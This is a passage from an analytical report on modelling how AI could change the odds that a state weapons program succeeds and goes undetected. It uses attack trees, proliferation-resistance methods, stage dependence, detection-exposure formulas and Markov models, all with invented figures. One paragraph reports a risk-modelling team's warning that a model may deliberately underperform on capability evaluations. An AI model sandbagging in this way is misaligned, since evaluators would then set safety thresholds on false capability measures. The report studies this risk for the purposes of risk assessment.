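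Errors also arise when one step serves two parts of a tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example in which an attacker needs either step a or step b, and also either step b or step c. The costs are 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. Step b meets both needs, so the cheapest attack costs 2. Adding up costs gate by gate from the bottom of the tree gives 4, because it counts b twice. A state program could have the same structure if one facility served two stages. An AI tool that made the facility cheaper would then save money only once.

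Counting a shared step twice does not affect the results for skill or parallel time, because those rules take only the highest or lowest value. For costs and probabilities, the analyst has to keep track of shared steps, which is hard in general. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding even the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when steps can be shared, so no known method is fast for every large tree. Their method redraws the tree as a more compact diagram, which tends to stay manageable in practice. For a tree with only a few stages, an analyst can list the minimal attacks.

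### The Generation IV method

The Generation IV International Forum has applied similar reasoning to state programs for two decades. In its method for assessing nuclear energy systems, the analyst identifies pathways, sequences of actions that could lead to a weapon, and divides each into segments. For five of the method's six measures, the analyst estimates each segment separately and combines the results.

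| Measure | What the analyst estimates | How segments combine |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance of failure for technical reasons | Chance of failure for the pathway, calculated from its segments |
| Cost | Money and staff needed | Sum |
| Time | Minimum time needed | Sum for work in sequence, with an allowance for parallel work |
| Fissile material type | How useful the nuclear material would be for a weapon | Estimated once for the whole pathway |
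| Detection probability | Chance that inspections and monitoring detect the activity | 1 − product of the chances of escaping detection |
| Detection resource efficiency | Energy production that a given inspection effort can cover | Total inspection effort, with an allowance for instruments that cover several segments |

The detection formula assumes that the segments are independent. The other rules closely match those for an AND gate, so the method uses a separate rule for each quantity.

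Analysts compare pathways in pairs or groups on the six measures and set aside those that are worse on every one. The remaining pathways form what the forum calls the efficient frontier, which is equivalent to a Pareto front. The goal is to find the pathways a state would most likely pursue, so that designers and inspectors can concentrate on them. The forum does not merge the measures into a score because weighting them would require strong assumptions about what a state cares about, such as how much delay it would accept to avoid detection.

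AI could change which pathways those are. Suppose, with invented figures, that one pathway takes 60 months and costs 200 units, while a second takes 70 months and costs 220. If they are otherwise equal, an analyst can ignore the second. If AI then cuts the second pathway's time by a fifth and leaves the first unchanged, the second takes 56 months and joins the frontier. An average over all pathways might hardly change, but the state would have a new option and inspectors would have another pathway to watch.

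The method compares energy systems against a given state. To assess AI, analysts would have to adapt it to compare the same state with and without a tool. AI's effect fits most naturally under technical difficulty, which depends on the skills the analyst assumes the state has. The forum already expects estimates of difficulty to fall over time as states learn.

The forum's example scales are also too coarse to show small gains. A chance of technical failure between 75% and 95% counts as "high", and a duration of one to ten years counts as "medium". The broad gains, which include a gain at stage C, cut the example program's chance of failure from 88% to 81% and its duration from 60 months to 48, but both would stay in the same categories. These categories are only examples, and the forum also allows continuous numbers, which an assessment of modest AI gains would need.

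*Utility of Social Modeling for Proliferation Assessment* (Coles, Brothers and colleagues, 2009) suggests that all six measures, even the technical ones, have social aspects, and that analysts could include behavioural and cultural factors more explicitly. This fits the argument that organisation can hold back a state program as much as any technical stage.

### Criticism and defence of the method

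The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the Generation IV method and five similar ones in 2013. It judged their basic approach sound for organising data and comparing nuclear fuel cycles, and found their usual measures reasonable. But it criticised how analysts had applied them.

The main problem was expert judgement, on which all six methods depend. None included an account of how analysts had selected the experts. Some relied on questionnaires, which the committee considered a poor substitute for a structured discussion in which experts explain their estimates and challenge each other's. The forum's 2011 revision had warned that informal consultation often gives biased or flawed answers, but the committee found its remedies insufficient.

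The committee also found little analysis of uncertainty. Only two of the six methods had any reported test of how the results changed with the assumptions, and these tests covered only some of the inputs. None of the methods included facts about a specific state, so the committee concluded that they assess proliferation resistance and not proliferation risk. It advised analysts to make that distinction clear to decision makers.

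Policymakers had made little use of the methods. Despite repeated requests, the committee learned of only two cases, both involving the Generation IV method. One was a US comparison of future fuel cycles, which did not identify a preferred option. The other was a study of a spent-fuel recycling technique, which the United States used in part to justify a change of policy towards South Korea. For most decisions, officials relied on teams of experts assembled for the specific question. Some officials did not want to depend on a single combined score, although the committee noted that none of the methods has to produce one.

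Supporters say the method is mature and that engineers use it. *Status of the Gen-IV Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PRPP) Evaluation Methodology* (2014) calls it "mature, generic, and comprehensive". *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PR&PP) Evaluation Methodology*, an overview by the forum's working group, says national and international groups have used it to inform reactor designs and inspection plans. The working group was still active a decade after the review, when Cheng (2023) described its work with reactor designers in *Gen-IV PR&PP*.

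These uses partly answer the charge of low utility, because the committee looked mainly at policy decisions and the method was also meant for designers. They do not show that the estimates are accurate. *Implementation of the PR&PP Methodology*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the method does not itself require a formal process for consulting experts. That makes the method easier to use early in design, but it also allows the informal practices that the committee criticised.

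The committee's criticism applies equally to a tree for AI and weapons, because its probabilities would also come mostly from experts. A tree at least makes the assumptions easy to test. If the estimate for stage C of the example program could be wrong by ten percentage points either way, the overall chance of success could be anywhere from 0.081 to 0.161. The same error at stage A gives a range of only 0.108 to 0.134. An analyst with limited access to experts should therefore ask them mostly about stage C.

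## Dependence between stages

When success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, as with Righetti's surgeons, multiplying the average chances of success instead of the conditional ones gives the wrong answer. The same managers, specialists and AI tools may work on every stage of a weapons program, so this error can distort estimates of both the risk and how much AI changes it.

### Strong and weak programs

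Suppose half of all programs are well run and have a 0.9 chance of success at each of five stages. The other half are badly run and have a 0.3 chance at each. The average chance at every stage is 0.6, and multiplying five of these averages gives 0.078. The true average is

(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) ÷ 2 = (0.590 + 0.002) ÷ 2 = 0.296

This is nearly four times as high. The next table follows 1,000 such programs through the stages.

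| Stage completed | Strong programs left | Weak programs left | Chance at this stage, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | |
| A | 450 | 150 | 0.60 |
| B | 405 | 45 | 0.75 |
| C | 365 | 14 | 0.84 |
| D | 328 | 4 | 0.88 |
| E | 295 | 1 | 0.89 |

The average of 0.6 is correct only at stage A. Most weak programs drop out early, so nearly all those that reach stage E are strong, and the average chance of passing it is close to 0.9. Multiplying the values in the last column gives the correct answer, 0.296.

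Now suppose AI helps only the weak half of programs and raises their chance at each stage from 0.3 to 0.4. The average chance per stage rises to 0.65, and the product of the averages rises by 49%, from 0.078 to 0.116. The true average rises by only 1.3%, from 0.296 to 0.300. A weak program's chance of finishing more than quadruples, but only from 0.2% to 1.0%, so about four more programs finish in every 1,000, counting strong and weak together. Multiplying the averages overstates the gain because it spreads it across every program, including the strong ones that were already likely to finish.

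For a single state, the two halves can represent an analyst's uncertainty about how well the program is run. The program's real chance of success is then either 0.59 or 0.002, not the average of 0.296. Finding out which kind of program it is would help the analyst far more than refining the estimate for any one stage.

### When the errors reverse

If AI helps the strong programs instead, multiplying the averages understates the gain. Raising the strong half's chance at each stage from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the product of the averages by 23% but the true average by 31%. An analyst therefore needs to know both the average benefit and which programs receive it.

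The error in the level of risk reverses when programs that are stronger at one stage are weaker at another, so multiplying the average chances overstates the risk. Suppose each state has one good team and must assign it to either stage B or stage C. Half the programs assign it to B and have a 0.9 chance of completing B and a 0.3 chance of completing C. The other half assign it to C, and their chances are reversed. The average chance is 0.6 at each stage, which gives a product of 0.36, but every program's real chance of completing both stages is 0.27. If AI raises the chance at whichever stage lacks the good team from 0.3 to 0.4, the real chance rises by a third, while the product of the averages rises by only 17%.

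When stages depend on each other very strongly, the weakest-link model applies again. Suppose the example program's five chances (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8) were averages across many programs instead of conditional chances. If the stages were independent, 12% of programs would finish. If every program able to complete stage C could also complete all the other stages, 30% would finish, and improving stages other than C would not raise that share. The strict minimum is wrong for conditional chances, but it can be right for average ones when a single quality, such as competent management, determines success at every stage.

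### Common causes

Reliability engineers have for decades studied a similar problem called common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 times. But if the same crew maintains both pumps, one mistake could disable them together.

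The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), describes a simple way to include this, the beta-factor model. It divides a component's chance of failure, Q, into an independent part and a shared part:

Q = (1 − β) × Q + β × Q

Here β is the fraction of failures whose cause disables the whole group. With an invented β of 0.1, the chance that both pumps fail is about 0.009² + 0.001, or 0.0011, which is 11 times the figure for independent pumps. With a third pump, the chance that all three fail would still be about 0.0010, because the shared cause would disable the third pump too. The NRC's plant models use a more detailed version, which estimates from failure records how often an event disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

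These models usually cover only similar components within one system, because there is little data on failures that cross between systems. One such failure occurred in 1998, when the packing failed in both a motor-driven and a turbine-driven pump at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The NRC recommends treating this kind of shared failure as an uncertainty instead of modelling it explicitly. The stages of a weapons program are closer to this cross-system case, because the work differs from stage to stage but the managers and AI tools may be the same.

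Shared failures make a program more likely to finish, although they make a plant with backup pumps more likely to fail. The plant needs only one working pump, so it is worse off when failures coincide, whereas a program needs every stage to work. If each of five stages fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, 59% of programs finish. If all the failures come from one common cause, 90% finish, because the failures fall on the same 10% of programs.

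An AI assistant used throughout a program could be a common cause of both success and failure. It might improve all five stages, or a systematic error in its advice might spoil several at once. Suppose the assistant has a 90% chance of delivering the broad gains in success and a 10% chance of having an unnoticed flaw that cuts the chance of success at every stage by a fifth. The example program's overall chance would be

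0.9 × 0.195 + 0.1 × 0.040 = 0.179

This is 48% above the baseline, compared with 61% for a reliable assistant. If each stage instead had an independent 10% chance of a flaw, the average gain would be only 40%. A shared flaw therefore reduces the average gain less than equally common separate flaws, but it does more harm where the program relies on a backup. If the same assistant guides both routes through stage C, its error may ruin both.

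### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics distrust any estimate made by multiplying many guessed probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages that lead to an outcome, guessing a probability for each, and multiplying them to get a very small number.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had not imagined how different Trump's prospects would look after four successes.

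Yudkowsky identifies three faults in such estimates:

- People use unconditional probabilities, or do not adjust them enough for successes they have only imagined.
- They overlook alternative routes, so they treat some stages as necessary when they are not.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding more stages can push any total towards zero.

Using 0.6 at all five stages for the mixed group of programs is an example of the first fault. The right figure for stage E is 0.89, which would look overconfident to someone still thinking of the average program. The third fault can be just as serious. If the real chance at each of ten stages is 0.95 but the estimate uses 0.8, the total comes out at 0.11 instead of 0.60.

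Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In a reply added to Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said his estimates were already conditional and the alternative routes seemed much less likely than the main one. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

Kaufman's reply is a good defence of the method, because a product of truly conditional probabilities is correct by definition. The Trump example is also only one case, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But estimates described as conditional may not actually be conditional. One commenter on the post noted that Kaufman had to adjust about 30 probabilities for all the earlier successes, which is a daunting task.

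Adding the probabilities of alternative routes can produce the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post, describes how slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes can make an event seem almost certain. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. An analyst who guesses 10% for each and adds the guesses gets 100%.

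The number of steps therefore matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI, recommends splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it. Smaller steps are easier to match to evidence, but experts may imagine different ways of completing them, so the combined estimates may not describe any coherent scenario. The method also leaves out steps that are helpful but not necessary, and steps whose ways of failing are already counted elsewhere. These rules address the second fault and limit the third.

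### Putting dependence into a model

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of actor, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the harm from a success.
3. Estimate these factors without AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI capability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
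5. Ask experts what each factor would be if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible results.

Experts first make their estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them. For each factor, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

Murray and colleagues combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each variable to those that depend on it. For the mixed group of programs, a network could have one node for the quality of management, with arrows to all five stages. The network's probabilities can also be updated with new evidence. Once a program has completed stages A and B, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 90%, and its chance of completing the other three stages is 0.66. Multiplying the average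 probabilities for those three stages would give 0.22.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks partly because they can combine expert opinion with data. An analyst can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. For example, an expert might put the probability of success at 0.6, and the analyst might count that as ten cases. If four of five real cases then succeed, the new estimate is (6 + 4) ÷ 15, or 0.67. With so few known state programs, the estimate would usually depend mostly on the expert's opinion.

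The last step of the SaferAI method uses Monte Carlo simulation, which is repeated random sampling. Each sample picks one expert and draws every factor from that expert's estimates. If one expert gave 0.9 for all five stages and another gave 0.3, the product would average 0.296, whereas averaging the two experts' answers before multiplying would give 0.078. A simulation that mixed different experts' answers at random would also average 0.078, so running thousands of simulations does not by itself account for dependence.

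The method also captures some other kinds of dependence. Each scenario fixes the type of actor, which avoids mixing very strong and very weak attackers. The chance of success at each step also depends on the AI's benchmark score, so a more capable AI can improve several steps together. But the method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although better odds would probably attract more attackers. If the two rise together, multiplying their averages understates the expected harm.

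Murray and colleagues also warn of a common cause in the evidence that could lower the estimates in every scenario at once. Evaluators may fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, either because they do not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect that, if a risk model explicitly included this possibility, its probability would matter more than any other parameter.

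### The cyber study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by SaferAI and its collaborators, applies the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. For each scenario, the study compares expected annual losses without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that can solve every task in the two benchmarks used.

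The study separates volume uplift from efficacy uplift, the ratio by which AI raises an attack's chance of success. With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rise in seven of the nine scenarios, and efficacy rises in a different set of seven. In the data-theft scenario, expected losses rise even though the chance of success does not, partly because this scenario has one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks.

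The study measures each factor's contribution using logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. For example, if the number of attacks doubled and the chance of success rose by half, total risk would triple, with 63% of the increase due to the number of attacks and 37% to the chance of success. No single factor contributes the most in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker never contributes the most, partly because more attempts raise the risk of detection by the police.

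All four factors also contribute about equally to the uncertainty, so knowing one exactly would still leave the total uncertain. A single state program has a fixed number of actors and perhaps a fixed number of attempts, so the chance of success accounts for much more of both the gain and the uncertainty.

The espionage scenario is the closest to a state program, and there the AI of October 2025 lowers the estimated risk. The stated reasons are that AI tools would cause friction and might mislead their users. Small reductions in all four factors multiplied into a larger one, an example of one source of bad advice affecting several factors. But the result is weak evidence that AI hinders states, because the study attributes part of the fall to how the estimates were made. The ranges with AI were narrower and less skewed than those without, which lowered the averages.

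Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, produced those estimates by playing five invented cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Even that one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, several low estimates produce a much lower total, and the two groups' figures for the increase in risk sometimes differed by more than tenfold. The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people because they all ran on the same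 model and may have shared its errors. The cyber study calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

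## Speed, concealment and scale acting together

A program on course to complete every technical stage can still fail if outsiders discover and stop it. An analyst therefore has to combine its chance of technical success with how long it takes and how visible it is during that time.

### A race against discovery

At a detection rate of 1% a month, the example program's chance of getting through all 60 months undetected is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 0.547. A continuous version of the calculation gives almost the same answer and is easier to work with:

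chance of staying undetected = exp(−h × T)

Here h is the monthly detection rate, T is the program's length in months, and exp(−x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. The product h × T is the program's exposure. If h is 0.01 and T is 60, the exposure is 0.6 and the chance of avoiding detection is 0.549.

A 20% cut in either the time or the detection rate reduces exposure from 0.6 to 0.48. Both cuts together reduce it to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.384. Gains in time and concealment therefore multiply, but inside the exponent, so their combined effect depends on the program's initial exposure.

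| | Detection rate 1% a month | Detection rate 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline chance of staying undetected | 0.549 | 0.050 |
| Time or detection rate cut by 20% | 0.619 | 0.091 |
| Both cut by 20% | 0.681 | 0.147 |
| Gain from both cuts together | 13.2 points | 9.7 points |
| Sum of the two separate gains | 14.0 points | 8.2 points |

At a detection rate of 1% a month, the two gains overlap slightly, because the first cut leaves less exposure for the second to remove. At 5% a month, discovery is almost certain without the cuts, and each cut achieves more once the other has made escape a realistic possibility. For 20% cuts to a 60-month program, the gains switch from overlapping to reinforcing each other at about 2% a month. An analyst who knows only that the rate is between 1% and 5% cannot tell which of the two applies.

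If the detection rate varies, the formula has to add up the rate over time. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used the same exponential to estimate how long large groups could keep a secret. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as members of the group died, which is impossible because a leak can't be undone. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes this error by adding up the rate in this way.

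For a program in stages, exposure is the sum of each stage's detection rate times its length, so the speedup that saves the most time may not reduce the risk of discovery the most. Suppose the detection rate were 1.75% a month during stage C and 0.5% a month during the other stages. Total exposure would still be 0.6. Cutting the time for the four easier stages by 20% would save 7.2 months but reduce exposure by only 0.036, while the same cut at C would save 4.8 months and reduce exposure by 0.084.

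### Success and detection together

If technical success and detection are independent, the chance that a program finishes without discovery is the product of the two:

joint chance = chance of technical success × exp(−h × T)

| | Technical success | Staying undetected | Joint chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.121 | 0.549 | 0.066 |
| Gains outside C | 0.177 | 0.655 | 0.116 |
| Broad gains | 0.195 | 0.681 | 0.133 |

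The broad gains double the joint chance, although none of them improves any single quantity by more than 20%. Technical success contributes a factor of 1.61 and lower exposure a factor of 1.24. Even with no help on the work at C, the hardest stage, the other gains raise the joint chance to 1.75 times its baseline.

If the detection rate started at 5% a month, the broad gains would multiply the joint chance by 4.7 but raise it by only 2.3 percentage points, from 0.006 to 0.029, compared with 6.6 points when the rate starts at 1%. A closely watched program therefore gains more in proportion but less in absolute terms. Whether these gains matter for a capability threshold depends on whether the threshold measures proportional or absolute change.

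Good management probably helps a program both solve technical problems and keep secrets, so assuming that the two are independent is convenient but can mislead. Suppose half of all programs have a 0.2 chance of technical success and a 0.7 chance of staying undetected, while the other half have chances of 0.04 and 0.4. Multiplying the average chances gives a 0.066 chance of achieving both, but multiplying within each half first gives the true average of 0.078.

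Discovery may also fail to stop a program. The first inspections in North Korea by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civil nuclear sites, found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomacy then failed to stop it from building a bomb, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts. If discovery stopped the example program only half the time, its joint chance would be 0.094 at the baseline and 0.164 with the broad gains. The gains would still make the joint chance 1.75 times as high, but less of the increase would come from speed and concealment.

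Discovery also has to come early enough for others to act. The nuclear engineer William Charlton included this condition in a version of the three-term risk equation, where one term is the probability that a state succeeds "without timely detection". He presented it at a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011). If other states needed 12 months to respond, they would have to discover the 60-month example program in its first 48 months. Cutting the program by 20%, to 48 months, would cut that window by 25%, to 36 months.

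### Scale against visibility

AI could also let a program make more attempts. Two independent attempts at the whole program would raise the chance of at least one technical success from 0.121 to 0.227. But if the second attempt doubled the detection rate and discovery ended both attempts, the chance of staying undetected would fall from 0.549 to 0.301. The chance of succeeding undetected would then rise only from 0.066 to 0.068. With three attempts and triple the detection rate, it would fall to 0.053.

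If discovering one of the two attempts gave no clue to the other, the chance that at least one finished undetected would be 0.128. The value of scale therefore depends on whether the attempts share the risk of discovery.

Other gains can make scale more worthwhile. With the broad gains in place, a second attempt that doubles the detection rate raises the joint chance from 0.133 to 0.163, though it added almost nothing at the baseline. An assessor who tested extra scale alone would conclude that it was useless and miss its effect when combined with speed and concealment.

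Grimes's model gives one reason why larger programs might be easier to discover. If each person involved has a small chance p of revealing the secret in a year, a group of N people has a yearly exposure rate of

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small values this is close to p × N, so doubling the staff roughly doubles the rate. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model to groups that grow. A hypothetical secret shared by public health bodies would have a 50% chance of coming out within 171 weeks. Adding a growing number of researchers cut that time to 50 weeks.

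The model's weak point is the value of p, the chance per person per year of a leak. Grimes estimated it from three exposed scandals: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates run from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million. For a program of 1,000 people lasting five years, these give a 2% to 66% chance of a leak. Grimes counted whole workforces, including many people who probably knew nothing, which biases p downward, but using only secrets that came out biases it upward. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders.

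The formula is still useful for labour savings. Exposure to leaks depends on the number of people multiplied by the time they work, so if AI does a fifth of the work at a stage, exposure there falls by about 20% whether the program shortens the stage or shrinks the team. If the chance of detection depends only on how long a facility operates, it falls only when the program finishes sooner.

A larger program could be easier to find but harder to assess, so other states might know about it and still respond too late. In an article for Good Authority, the nuclear security researcher Alex Bollfrass reports that US and British intelligence estimates of nuclear programs during the Cold War were correct well over 90% of the time, but less often for larger and more complex programs. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. This is consistent with Grimes, because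 detecting a program and judging its progress are different tasks.

### When secrecy costs time

Speed and concealment also affect each other directly. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, argues in IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) that pressure to hide makes weapons programs less efficient and gives others more time to detect them. Iraq and Libya tried to build weapons in secret and failed, but North Korea succeeded.

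A precaution that cuts the detection rate by 20% but makes the program 25% longer leaves exposure unchanged, because 0.8 × 1.25 is 1. The example program would take 75 months instead of 60 and would be no more likely to escape discovery. Conversely, adding resources to shorten a stage could draw attention. A program that became 20% shorter but 25% more visible per month would finish sooner with the same exposure as before.

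Secrecy can damage the technical work too. According to an ISSF roundtable on Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, secrecy in the Soviet biological weapons program, together with rigid planning, shortages and political interference, led staff to concentrate on correct procedure and sometimes to fake results. Suppose a precaution cut the example program's detection rate by 20%, but lengthened the program by 10% and reduced the chance of success at each stage by 2%. The joint chance would still fall, from 0.066 to 0.064.

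An analyst can therefore count one gain twice. Suppose AI saves the program 12 months, and managers use those months for precautions that cut the detection rate by 20%. The program still takes 60 months, so its exposure is 0.48 and its chance of staying undetected is 0.619. An analyst who enters both a 48-month schedule and the lower detection rate would get 0.681 instead. The broad gains avoid this error only on the assumption that the tool both shortens the schedule and lowers the detection rate.

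How much concealment matters also depends on how a state pursues a weapon. Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* distinguishes hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. A hedging state builds up civil technology and postpones the decision to make a weapon, while a sheltered one relies on a powerful protector. A sprinting state works quickly and openly, so its detection rate hardly matters, and the broad gains would raise its chance of success by 61% instead of doubling it.

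### Markov models of proliferation

Engineers have built the race between completion and discovery into models of states that divert material from civil nuclear systems. Yue, Cheng and Bari (2008), in *A Markov Model Approach to Proliferation-Resistance Assessment of Nuclear Energy Systems*, used a Markov model, in which a program moves between conditions at rates that depend only on its present condition. They included false alarms, concealment and human performance. In a simple model of this kind, a stage can end in completion, technical failure or discovery. If these have monthly rates of c, f and h,

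chance of completing the stage = c ÷ (c + f + h)

With invented rates of 4% for completion, 4% for technical failure and 2% for discovery, a program completes the stage 40% of the time, fails technically 40% of the time and is discovered 20% of the time. Halving the discovery rate reduces discovery to 11%, but completion rises only to 44%, because half the programs that escape discovery fail technically. Better concealment therefore helps a program less when the program is likely to fail technically.

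In *A Software Package for the Assessment of Proliferation Resistance* (2014), Jankovsky, Aldemir and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They used a Markov model from Brookhaven National Laboratory to run 65,532 scenarios for a hypothetical nuclear system, then sorted the results into groups. The table gives the averages for four groups, with technical failure calculated as the remainder.

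| Group | Weeks needed | Detected | Failed technically | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 756 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 391 | 98.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 33 | 81.8% | 14.8% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 31 | 49.3% | 41.1% | 9.6% |

Group 2 takes about half as long as group 1 but has no better chance of success, because even 391 weeks is long enough to make detection almost certain. Groups 3 and 4 take nearly the same time, but detection is 32 points lower in group 4 than in group 3. Success is only six points higher, because most of the programs that escape detection fail for technical reasons. Every scenario in group 4 also lacks one of the four categories of safeguards, so its lower detection comes from weaker inspections.

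More activity did not always help the diverting state. At one point in the system, high rates of diversion were uncommon in group 4, perhaps because they raised visibility a lot and speed only a little. High rates were common in that group at another point. The system is hypothetical and the scenarios don't involve AI, but they give reason not to assume that extra scale always carries the same penalty.

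In these scenarios, outside intervention halts a program once safeguards detect it. *Modeling and evaluating proliferation resistance of nuclear energy systems* (Yue, Cheng and Bari, 2013) extends the approach to states that switch between covert and overt strategies. The extended approach suits AI assessments better, because a tool that speeds up the remaining work could help a state finish openly after its program was discovered.

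### A model with AI on both sides

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, applies the contest between hiding and detection to the whole world over ten years. One index measures technology that helps states evade detection and the other measures the technology of detection. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

gap = hiding index − detection index

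The indices start at 20 and 50, so the gap starts at −30. The hiding index follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, driven by commercial AI and other general technologies. The detection index rises in steps, by five points in year 3 and four in year 7, because governments have tended to improve monitoring after crises. A formula then converts the gap into a chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

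This chance is 98% when detection leads by ten points, 55% when the indices are level and 12% when hiding leads by ten. It never falls below 10%. States make covert attempts at a combined rate of 5% a year. In some scenarios this rate can rise to as much as 20% a year when hiding has a large lead, because states that had held back might then try.

Allison and Herzog combine three speeds of AI progress with two plans for detection. In the "moonshot" plan, detection gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and each point of advantage has more effect. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

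| AI progress (time for hiding capabilities to double) | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, extra attempts | Moonshot, extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The moonshot nearly eliminates the risk when AI progress is slow and halves it in the middle case. When capabilities double every seven months, it makes almost no difference unless the number of attempts also responds to the gap. Allison and Herzog conclude that controls on the enabling technologies and efforts to reduce states' desire for weapons would then do more than better detectors.

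Most of these results depend on when hiding overtakes detection. The chance of detection falls so steeply around that point that the expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 0.045 for each year that hiding is ahead. With ordinary upgrades, hiding overtakes detection after about 6.3 years with limited AI, 4.4 with disruptive AI and 1.1 with transformative AI. In the transformative case, the moonshot delays this by only about four months.

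The results therefore depend heavily on the starting values and growth rates, which are assumptions. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, not a predictive tool. They find the results most sensitive to the increase in attempts and to the minimum chance of detection. They write that raising this minimum from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the transformative case. By their formula, however, the highest possible chance of escaping detection would fall only from 90% to 85%, which would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts by about 6%.

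The model also assumes that bureaucracy and slow procurement hold back detection but not concealment, which improves along a smooth curve. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to integrate new technologies into nuclear programs, as they did in the past, but reply that general-purpose AI is different because many states will already have people who can use it. That is plausible for software, but less so for a whole program, where staff still have to change how they organise and test physical work.

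For a state that has already decided to build a weapon, the rate of attempts no longer matters, and the model is left with a single chance of detection per attempt. The model combines speed and concealment in one index and gives a program no duration, so it cannot separate the effect of a shorter schedule from that of a lower monthly detection rate. It also has no term for technical failure, so an undetected attempt in the table may not have produced a finished weapon.

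Converting a chance of detection into a monthly rate is one way to connect the two approaches. Allison and Herzog cite an IAEA target of about 90% for detecting the diversion of significant amounts of material. Over 60 months, a 90% chance would correspond to a rate of 3.8% a month, at which gains in speed and concealment would reinforce each other. The model's minimum chance of 10% would correspond to about 0.18% a month over the same period, and the gains would then overlap.

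### AI on the detecting side

Better detection can offset a program's gains. If AI inside the example program cuts the detection rate by 20% while AI outside it raises the rate by 25%, the rate stays at 1% a month. The other broad gains would still lift the joint chance from 0.066 to 0.121. To cancel them completely, the detection rate would have to more than double, to about 2.2% a month, because it would be offsetting better technical work as well as a faster schedule. For a program with an initial detection rate of 5% a month, an increase to 7.2% would be enough.

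There are too few historical cases to estimate these rates, but the cases show that the rates depend on the inspection system. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, seven states without nuclear weapons pursued them while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none acquired them while still a party. But basic safeguards, which concentrate on declared sites, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, has had only one known test against a state pursuing weapons. That test was in Iran, where inspectors found undeclared activities.

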